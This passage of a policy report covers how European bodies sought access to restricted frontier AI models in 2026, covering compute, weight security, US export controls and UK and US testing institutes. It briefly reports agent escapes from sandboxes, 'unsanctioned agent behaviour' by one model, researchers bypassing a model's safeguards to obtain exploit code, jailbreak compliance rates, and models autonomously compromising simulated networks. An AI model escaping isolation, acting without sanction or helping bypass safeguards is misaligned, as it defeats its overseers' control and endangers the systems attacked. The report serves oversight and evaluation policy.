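A thorough evaluation needs many attempts at each task, so the testers would run several copies of the model at once. Ten copies on 16 accelerators each, running day and night for three weeks, would use about 81,000 accelerator-hours. All of JUPITER running together provides that much in less than three and a half hours. The leading American developers don't publish the size of their models, but a model ten times as large would need only 125 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each to hold its weights.

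Using these machines would still take some preparation. Scientists share them and usually submit jobs to a queue, whereas an AI agent may need to run for days without interruption. The evaluators also need separate computers to simulate the company networks that the agent is supposed to attack. Someone has to connect the two without letting the agent reach the rest of the supercomputer or the internet, and the escapes of summer 2026 show why this isolation matters.

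The accelerators come from the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Once a machine is running in Jülich or Bologna, the US government can't shut it down as easily as it could cut off access to an American cloud service. But Europe would need American chips to replace or expand the machine, so this dependence grows over time.

Hardware also helps only if the evaluators have the model's weights. To test Claude Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra on the developer's servers, they need a large enough allowance of model calls more than they need their own computing power.

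Commission staff may also lack everyday experience with current AI models. Grimm reports, based on private conversations, that the Commission was still using OpenAI's GPT-4o in late 2025 and had only recently moved to GPT-5.1 by June 2026. For confidential material, staff had outdated Llama models from Meta. This account is second-hand and doesn't show which models the safety unit uses. But officials who rarely work with current models may find it harder to recognise when a developer's claims about them are implausible.

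### Keeping a developer's weights safe

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters and can usually train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can't cancel the thief's access. A European body that stored a copy of Mythos would therefore be a target for foreign intelligence services and criminals.

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights in 2024. The lowest protects against amateurs, and the third against criminal groups and insiders. The fifth is meant to withstand the most capable states, even when the theft is one of their top priorities. They considered this level out of reach for AI companies at the time without help from national security agencies. Developers aren't perfectly secure, so a European host doesn't have to be either, but each additional copy of the weights gives thieves another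 target.

The public supercomputers are poorly suited to this task. They serve many researchers from many institutions, and an attacker could get in through any of their accounts. In May 2020 several European computing centres, including Jülich, had to cut off their users after attackers broke in with stolen login details. Operators have had years to improve their security since then, and they could separate part of a machine from the rest, but the separated part would be a special installation rather than the ordinary supercomputer in the table.

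Stanciuc reports that the Joint Research Centre runs the Chinese models it tests on its own secure computers. Anyone can download these models, so the centre has no secret weights to protect. It mainly has to prevent the models from doing damage and keep its test results confidential. This experience is useful, but it wouldn't persuade a developer to hand over a restricted model.

When OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026, Politico asked the Commission how it would keep that access from falling into the wrong hands. The Commission's spokesman promised the necessary precautions but gave no details, according to The Decoder. Storing the model's weights would require much stricter protection than having access to use it.

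A member state might manage this sooner than an EU body. The French defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, has had a classified supercomputer without an internet connection since 2025, and INESIA's members already work with the agency on testing the security of AI products. A computer built for military secrets is much closer to what a developer would expect. But AMIAD would be testing for France, and the Commission would have no automatic right to use the machine or see the results.

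The Commission can avoid the storage problem by sending its evaluators to the developer. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to an online workshop in January on "embedded evaluation". Independent evaluators would have much the same access to a company's models, documents and staff as its own employees, over an extended period. Participants will discuss questions including who could assess the evaluators' qualifications and what the evaluators would be free to publish. This arrangement protects the weights better than storing a second copy in Europe, but the evaluators depend on the developer's building, computers and continued consent.

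### The argument over resources

Benifei told AFP that the AI Office had nowhere near enough staff to match the risks. He called on the Commission to guarantee the office political backing, operational independence, resources and technical staff. Pandit, the Dublin researcher who questioned how the rules apply to testing, agreed that the office needed "far more people and technical expertise".

The Commission replies mainly by pointing to its powers. Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose" and says they have already forced companies to provide information, but gives no details. When members of Parliament raised doubts after the Mythos announcement, AI Office director Lucilla Sioli listed what the Commission would be able to demand from August, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Neither official said how many models the office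 can test in a year.

The Commission has a reasonable case for a small office. The AI Act makes developers pay for and carry out the evaluations, and a regulator can check their work without repeating all of it. If contractors ran the specialised tests, 40 capable people could review the documents of ten developers and look closely at one or two doubtful models.

This works only if the office can tell which models are doubtful. A developer can submit a tidy report even if it chose an easy test or made too little effort to draw out its model's abilities, and it takes an experienced tester to notice. The office also needs its own testers to supervise contractors, particularly contractors who know the developers better than they know the Commission. Benifei's criticism is therefore strongest on technical staff, since more lawyers would help with enforcement but not with judging whether a capability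 score is too low.

A large increase would take time even if the Commission agreed with him. When it set up the office, the Commission told member states that it had not counted on additional financing in the EU's 2021 to 2027 budget plan. Until the next plan begins in 2028, the Commission will probably have to take money and posts from other work to hire new testers.

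## What happened when Europe asked for access to restricted American models in 2026?

The Commission's shortage of testers mattered little in the spring of 2026, because the Commission had no restricted American model to test. OpenAI offered access to one in May without being asked. Anthropic did not let an EU agency use Claude Mythos until September, and for 18 days in June the US government required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's newest models.

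### The first talks, April and May

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and shared it with about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Kauno diena's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* mentions one recipient outside the United States, UK AISI. Participants were meant to find and fix security holes before attackers could exploit them, and Techzine reports that they could use the model only for defence. According to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, Anthropic said it limited access because the model was exceptionally good at finding such holes and could be misused.

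It is unclear how hard the EU tried at first. heise writes that it had pushed for access since April, but Cyber Daily reported on 12 May, after the four or five meetings with Anthropic, that the Commission had yet to discuss access. According to The Decoder, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos. The early meetings may have been about the model's risks, with a request for access coming later. If so, Anthropic had been slow to offer access but had not refused it.

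The AI Office had already formed a view of the model. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, said the office's analysis showed "significant capabilities" and linked the progress in cybersecurity to the model's general improvement, IAPP reported. She expected other models to catch up soon. The office had no access to the model, so its analysis must have relied on what Anthropic, the British institute and others had said or published.

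OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview on 7 May. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) presents it as a tool for people who defend computer systems. Four days later, OpenAI said it planned to offer both this model and the ordinary GPT-5.5 to the AI Office, according to *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026).

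The offer was part of a wider campaign. Raconteur reported that Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish bank BBVA and dozens of other European companies already had access to GPT-5.5. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, promised in an open letter to work with European policymakers, institutions and businesses. OpenAI thus had a commercial reason to be generous while its main competitor kept Europeans waiting.

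### Anthropic's offer to ENISA

EU officials met Anthropic's management in San Francisco in late May. Pulcini reported in *Cybersicurezza* that the company offered ENISA access on 31 May, according to an agency spokesperson. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing and become the first EU agency with access to Mythos.

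Some commentators treated the offer of access as if it were already access. On 17 June, *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, listed ENISA among the organisations that had received Mythos. About a week earlier, ENISA's spokesperson had said that the agency had not used the model, because the terms were still open. Another meeting with its experts was planned for the following week.

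Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that how to secure access on the European side was still an open question. Kauno diena also mentions the question of what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos. To find vulnerabilities in an agency's software, the model needs to see that software, and it runs on servers the agency doesn't control. An agency using it for defence may therefore reveal its own weaknesses to an American company. Evaluators can avoid this by letting the model attack a simulated network.

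### The American licence requirement

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce sent the company a letter that stopped both.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the instrument as an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports, without issuing a general rule. Anthropic now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer the models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world.

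The letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

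Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was also new. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order annulled.

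One department issued the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The restriction covered allied governments. *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models* (Newman, 2026) describes it as applying to foreign governments, companies and individuals, and Mayer Brown mentions no exception for any country. The department could legally have licensed ENISA, but the models were unavailable because Anthropic had switched both off for everyone, including Americans. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice.

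Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States and to the company's own foreign employees. The Commission now wants to discuss with experts the idea of having European evaluators work at Anthropic's offices, but the order would have cut off their access too.

The order may not have covered the older Mythos Preview. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that some Glasswing members could still use it a week later. Anthropic had made its offer to ENISA before Mythos 5 existed, so it might have been able to go ahead with the older model. However, Mayer Brown describes the order as covering Anthropic's "Mythos and Fable models", which could include the preview. Anthropic was also in a dispute with its own government and had little reason to test the order's scope for a foreign agency.

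### How the restriction ended

The US government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. The administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

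On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, in which he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". All the listed organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

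OpenAI also came under pressure. On the same day, it announced that only partners the US government had approved would get a preview of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit the release.

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models (ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*). Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. The company also promised the US government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers,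 and computing power for their tests.

None of these published reasons concerned Europe. Virkkunen had protested that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, but the US government settled the matter with Anthropic.

Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. The formal licence requirement had ended, but Mythos 5 was still available only to the approved American organisations. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to add others, some of them abroad.

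### From July to September

Regnier said on 1 July that the Commission wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing. He added that the Commission had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Two weeks later Anthropic appeared before the European Parliament's internal market committee. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. White reported in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Glasswing had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Greenberg said its participants had found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in the first month. The Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak said afterwards that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

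On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the three months from the model's release to selected partners in June. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, reached ENISA within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

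By then Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's latest version. The Commission told Bloomberg that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1 (republished in Business Standard as *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026). A person familiar with the matter said the British institute had not received 5.1 either. Access to one version evidently doesn't guarantee access to the next, so Stanciuc's October report on ENISA's access does not establish whether the agency can use the November releases, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

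### What each grant allowed

| Model | European recipient | Status | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Companies such as Deutsche Telekom and BBVA | In use by May | Cyber defence |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | The Commission, which did not say which department | Offered in May, available by 1 July | Cyber defence, though the Commission also hoped to monitor the model's release |
| Mythos, through Glasswing | ENISA | Offered on 31 May, not in use when the US order came | Cyber defence |
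| GPT-6 Astra | ENISA | Available by 10 September | Testing by a cybersecurity agency |
| Mythos 5 | ENISA | Available by 10 September, without version 5.1 | Testing by a cybersecurity agency |

The last two grants are the hardest to classify. "Testing" can mean checking how well a model finds holes in European software, or how much it would help an attacker. ENISA has an interest in both, and its spokesperson said in June that it wanted a clearer picture of the risks. Mythos 5 also suits a risk evaluation better than Fable 5 because it has fewer safeguards. But Glasswing allows only defensive use, and the months of negotiation were about the type and scope of ENISA's access, so the final terms may well be narrow. Whatever the terms, ENISA is a cybersecurity agency and is unlikely to test whether Mythos could help someone make a biological weapon.

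The AI Office does not appear to have tested any restricted model by December 2026. OpenAI's offer in May named the office, so some of its staff may have used GPT-5.5-Cyber. But when Regnier announced tests in September, he named ENISA as the tester. Virkkunen did not mention any tests by the office in her November remarks to journalists in Lisbon, which ECO reported.

The office was also still hiring the people who would do much of this work. In November it chose a group led by the consulting firm Capgemini to develop cyber evaluations and run them on demand, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The group includes the French testing laboratory LNE. The contract's subject suggests that it comes from the May 2025 tender, in which case the office took about 18 months to award it. Even with full access, the office could hardly have run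 a thorough cyber evaluation of Mythos in the spring.

### Did Europe lack a body that Anthropic could trust?

Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry and the Finnish security company WithSecure, argued in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that it was rational for Anthropic to leave Europe out. Britain had an institute built for testing, with secure procedures and close ties to the United States. The EU had legal powers but no laboratory that companies and security agencies would trust with such a model.

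She adds that Europe's law gave Anthropic a reason to stay away, since a closed preview might keep the model outside the AI Act. The US government, meanwhile, could cite national security. She calls this combination a "circular shield" because either justification leaves Europe without access.

The argument about trust explains some of the delay. Secure access on the European side was still unresolved in June, and an agency with an established testing laboratory could have resolved it faster. But the argument does not explain who got Mythos in April. Amazon, Apple and the Linux Foundation were useful partners because much of the world runs on their software, regardless of how well they could evaluate dangerous models. If the report about Mythos 5.1 is right, even the British institute, Ilves's example for Europe, did not get every version.

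The legal argument is weaker still. OpenAI was subject to the same law and offered its model anyway. From 1 July Anthropic offered the same underlying model to users worldwide as Fable 5, so withholding Mythos from ENISA could no longer keep that model outside the AI Act, yet ENISA still had to wait until September. Anthropic publicly gave misuse as its reason, and the claim that it feared the AI Act remains Ilves's inference.

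### Company choice or Washington?

The contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic is the best evidence that the companies' own choices mattered. In May both had powerful cyber models, were under American jurisdiction and expected the Commission to gain enforcement powers in August. OpenAI approached the Commission, while Anthropic held meetings. The comparison is imperfect because the companies had different models and different relations with the US government. Earlier in the year, the US defence department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was fighting the label in court. That dispute might have made Anthropic more cautious about foreign access, though it has not said so.

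Anthropic had made its offer and was negotiating terms when the US order arrived in June. The order applied whether or not the company agreed, so Axios has good reason to describe the Trump administration as blocking its allies from the most powerful models. According to Axios, the administration judges partners by how they can help the United States win the AI race, and the department can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

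But the US government was only partly responsible for the outcome. The licence requirement was in force for 18 of the 102 days between Anthropic's offer on 31 May and the Commission's confirmation on 10 September. The government's influence lasted longer, since Anthropic kept consulting it about foreign partners and foreign access remained uncertain over the summer. Still, Bloomberg says the US restrictions complicated talks that were already difficult. The order also applied equally to Britain and Canada rather than targeting the EU, so it is poor evidence for Ilves's view that distrust of Europe kept Mythos away.

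Europe's lack of access most plausibly had different causes at different times. Anthropic's caution, and perhaps the Commission's slowness to ask, kept Mythos out of Europe until the end of May. The US government then blocked an existing offer. Over the summer, the terms of ENISA's access and the US government's continuing say in the decision both caused delay, though only the people in the negotiations could tell how much each contributed.

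### Consent and permission

The Commission's enforcement powers may have strengthened its position with Anthropic in the last weeks of the negotiations, although Regnier credited "constructive engagement". Those powers give it no leverage over the US Department of Commerce.

A cooperative developer can't guarantee access either. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but complied within hours. It supports giving governments the power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. If OpenAI received a similar letter about GPT-6.2 Astra, its good relations with Brussels would not preserve ENISA's access.

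The Commission intends to plan for such a case in its guidance on structured access, but to prevent one, the EU needs an understanding with Washington. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June, but it had produced nothing concrete by July, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The EU had also sent a delegation to the United States to prepare a regular dialogue on technology, which is expected to cover frontier models. Regnier said at the time that European legislation was "not up for negotiation", but Washington objects to that legislation and may ask for changes to it in return.

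## How do the American and British institutes get access, and what do they share with the EU?

UK AISI published its own evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview within a week of Anthropic announcing the model in April 2026. ENISA did not get access to a Mythos model until September, even though the EU has a law on frontier models and Britain does not. UK AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, both get access by agreement with the developers. Events in September showed how much British access also depends on the White House.

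### Testing by consent in Britain

AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry, not a separate agency. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, told Parliament in a written answer in October 2025 that the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. He said it tests models before and after release, "in voluntary collaboration" with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

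Marta Granados Hernández, who holds a Google policy fellowship, writes for CEPA that the institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test their frontier models before deployment. The detailed terms do not appear to be public, but the tests show roughly what the institute receives. Before release, Google DeepMind gave it Gemini 3 and OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic gave it two successive versions of Mythos Preview. The institute's most recent cyber test used OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled.

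It is less clear who decides what the public learns. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had also seen the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan answered that the government gives no running commentary on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how many evaluations remain unpublished, or whether a developer can veto publication. The institute can evidently publish unwelcome findings, since it reported "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

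Developers get free expert testing in return. Granados Hernández reports that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025. She adds that government institutes have national-security information that the companies lack. A developer can also point to the institute's tests when politicians ask whether anyone independent has examined its model.

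### The 32-step attack

The AI Security Institute's best-known cyber test is a simulation called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to a small company's network and has to complete 32 steps, from first surveying the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that human experts would need 20 hours.

In April, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker with more time and money might do better. However, the simulation did not penalize actions that would set off an alarm in a real company.

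Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of the same model, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Ten attempts per version is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine total successes by chance nearly one time in five. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the first version had failed to solve, in three of ten attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely.

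Anthropic had not released a new model in between, so a regulator that tests only at release could have missed the change.

The institute soon needed harder tests, so the US security company SpecterOps helped it build Zero Energy, a simulated company network with proper defences and no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

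| Published in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
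| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All completed runs |

In Zero Energy, the models had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from a protected research department. They received no other instructions, and they devised new techniques and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours, which may be the time of the fastest run.

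The result has important limits. The computers had automatic protection, but no security team was watching the network, and the institute had switched off one of Windows' main defences for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. However, the institute considers the result a minimum for what the models can do, because it could have given them better tools, more money or human guidance.

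The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, whereas the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. A European body doing similar work would therefore have little trouble paying for the model's answers, but it would also need people who can build such a network and a developer willing to switch off the safeguards.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI also tests models with the developers' consent, but it is part of the Department of Commerce and so belongs to the government that has jurisdiction over those developers. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

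NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not yet been released. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. These arrangements give CAISI deep access, but they also prevent it from sharing everything it finds with foreigners.

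CAISI publishes some of its results, including some on models it can test without the developer's consent. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. European testers could have run the same test on DeepSeek's model because its weights are public.

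CAISI's position in Washington is less secure than its access suggests. Congress has not given it a permanent legal basis, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware. The administration forced out its director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. The Washington Post attributed this to White House concern about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. A European authority that relied on CAISI's judgment would have to consider whether political pressure could affect what CAISI tests or publishes.

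### What the June executive order changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department stopped foreign access to Anthropic's models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary system for models with advanced cyber capabilities, which it calls "covered frontier models".

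The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, uses classified tests to decide which models are covered. The departments in charge then work with developers on a framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government can also help developers choose those partners, who get early access so they can better secure critical infrastructure.

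The order doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the Secretary of Commerce a consultative role through the director of NIST, and even that was missing from the May draft, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. CAISI keeps its own agreements, which cover more than cyber risks. But the intelligence service decides on cyber risks, which worry European governments most, and its tests are secret.

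The draft had allowed up to 90 days of early access. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the industry feared this would delay products or stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that do their own testing. Shortening this to 30 days reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If British testers had to wait the full 30 days and then took the Code of Practice's 20 business days, the developer would have to hold back a finished model for about 58 days and would be tempted to shorten the British testing.

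The order does not mention foreign governments, so it is unclear whether an allied institute counts as a trusted partner. The framework might settle this, but it was not yet public. The administration finalised it in August (WCBI, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

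Under Section 3, the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department still acted against Anthropic under export control law, because the order leaves departments' existing powers unchanged. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes both measures as part of a shift towards treating access to frontier models as a matter of national security. The voluntary system therefore gives foreign testers no assurance that access will stay voluntary.

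### How independent is the British institute?

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety testing on 1 April 2024. They planned to align their scientific methods, share information about the capabilities and risks of models, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. The two institutes soon went further and tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites this evaluation as a precedent for joint work.

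Neither government appears to have announced an end to the memorandum. But the Trump administration has renamed the American institute, given it new priorities and renegotiated its agreements with developers, so the memorandum may no longer describe how the two institutes work together. It is a statement of intent and gives Britain no right of access to any American model.

Washington has also used technology cooperation as leverage over Britain before. In December 2025 it suspended a separate, non-binding September 2025 agreement on AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy until Britain made progress in trade talks, according to SITA's *Washington pozastavil implementáciu technologickej dohody s Britániou*.

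The June restriction formally applied to British testers too. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 15 June that Downing Street was seeking an exemption. The next day, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister was referring to tests that came before the restriction, and it remains unclear whether the institute kept any access during the 18 days the restriction lasted.

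On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners but not to the British institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

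Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, an American official defended it by saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

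Anthropic didn't tell the British why it withheld Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says the request was the cause, and the timing makes that plausible. But the institute was still able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. If the American official was right about the policy, either US testers had already finished with that model or OpenAI didn't follow the policy.

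The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had withdrawn the request, and Narayan announced the next day that the institute would again be able to test the most powerful models before release. Butcher credits Narayan's lobbying for the reversal. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

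The US government never formally banned British access in September. A request was apparently enough, at least for Anthropic. An export order becomes public sooner or later, and a company can challenge it in court, but an informal request gives the foreign tester nothing to challenge. The British institute can reach its own conclusions about a model once it has access, but it doesn't control whether it gets access.

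If developers permanently withdrew their consent, the institute would have no legal power to demand a model. According to Parallel Parliament, the government promised AI legislation in July 2025 when an MP asked about mandatory testing before release. But in a May 2026 Commons exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister was still describing the institute's work alongside "some voluntary requirements". The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected that the institute's pre-release tests had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. The amendments that Narayan planned in October would instead require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches.

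Without developers' consent, the institute could still test open-weight models and buy access to commercial ones. Its specialists and test networks would remain useful, but it would no longer get models early or receive versions without safeguards. The European Commission would then have the stronger legal position, since it can at least fine a developer that refuses.

### What reaches the EU

The EU gets the British institute's published reports at the same time as everyone else. These can be detailed enough to act on. For example, Europe's banks and governments can check their own defences against the weaknesses that the Zero Energy test exposed. The Commission has a direct interest in doing so because it was among the recent targets of AI-assisted attacks, according to The Jakarta Post. European testers can also freely use Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation software. But even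 with the reports and the software, they can't repeat a test on a model that only the British have received.

The EU and Britain also work together in an international network of institutes, which began in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

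The network's joint exercises have mostly dealt with testing methods. In the first, in 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of the general knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its ability in several languages and its tendency to invent information. They found that small differences in method could change the results. The second, in 2025, was the ten-language exercise on safeguards described earlier. A third that year examined AI agents and risks such as leaked data, fraud and cyberattacks.

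These exercises make results from different countries easier to compare and give the AI Office's staff some practice, but they don't provide access to restricted models. The first two used open-weight models, so no developer had to trust ten governments with confidential material.

The AI Office's direct links with the two institutes are weaker. It opened a technical dialogue with the American institute in Washington in July 2024, covering subjects that included watermarking AI-generated content. It is not clear that the dialogue has continued with CAISI since the change of administration. No formal agreement between the AI Office and either institute to share unpublished test results appears to be public. Informal exchanges may well take place, but the Commission can't rely on them when planning its enforcement.

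### The case for closer work with Britain

Thurnherr and colleagues argued in March 2025 that the AI Office and UK AISI had overlapping tasks and complementary strengths. UK AISI had by then evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none, but the AI Office could investigate infringements, which UK AISI could not. Testing the same models twice would waste scarce specialists' time, and incompatible methods would make the results hard to compare.

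They suggest that the two bodies could evaluate released models together, agree which of them tests what, and recognise each other's results. They could also use the same definition of a serious incident, so that an incident reported as serious in London would also count as serious in Brussels. Jointly funded training or staff exchanges would help with the shortage of testers.

However, the EU most lacks evaluations that need sensitive information or special access to a model. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that UK AISI and the AI Office work separately on these, because UK AISI holds companies' proprietary information and the AI Office is a regulator. Developers would worry, as with Germany's new institute, that what they show testers in confidence could be used in a case in Brussels.

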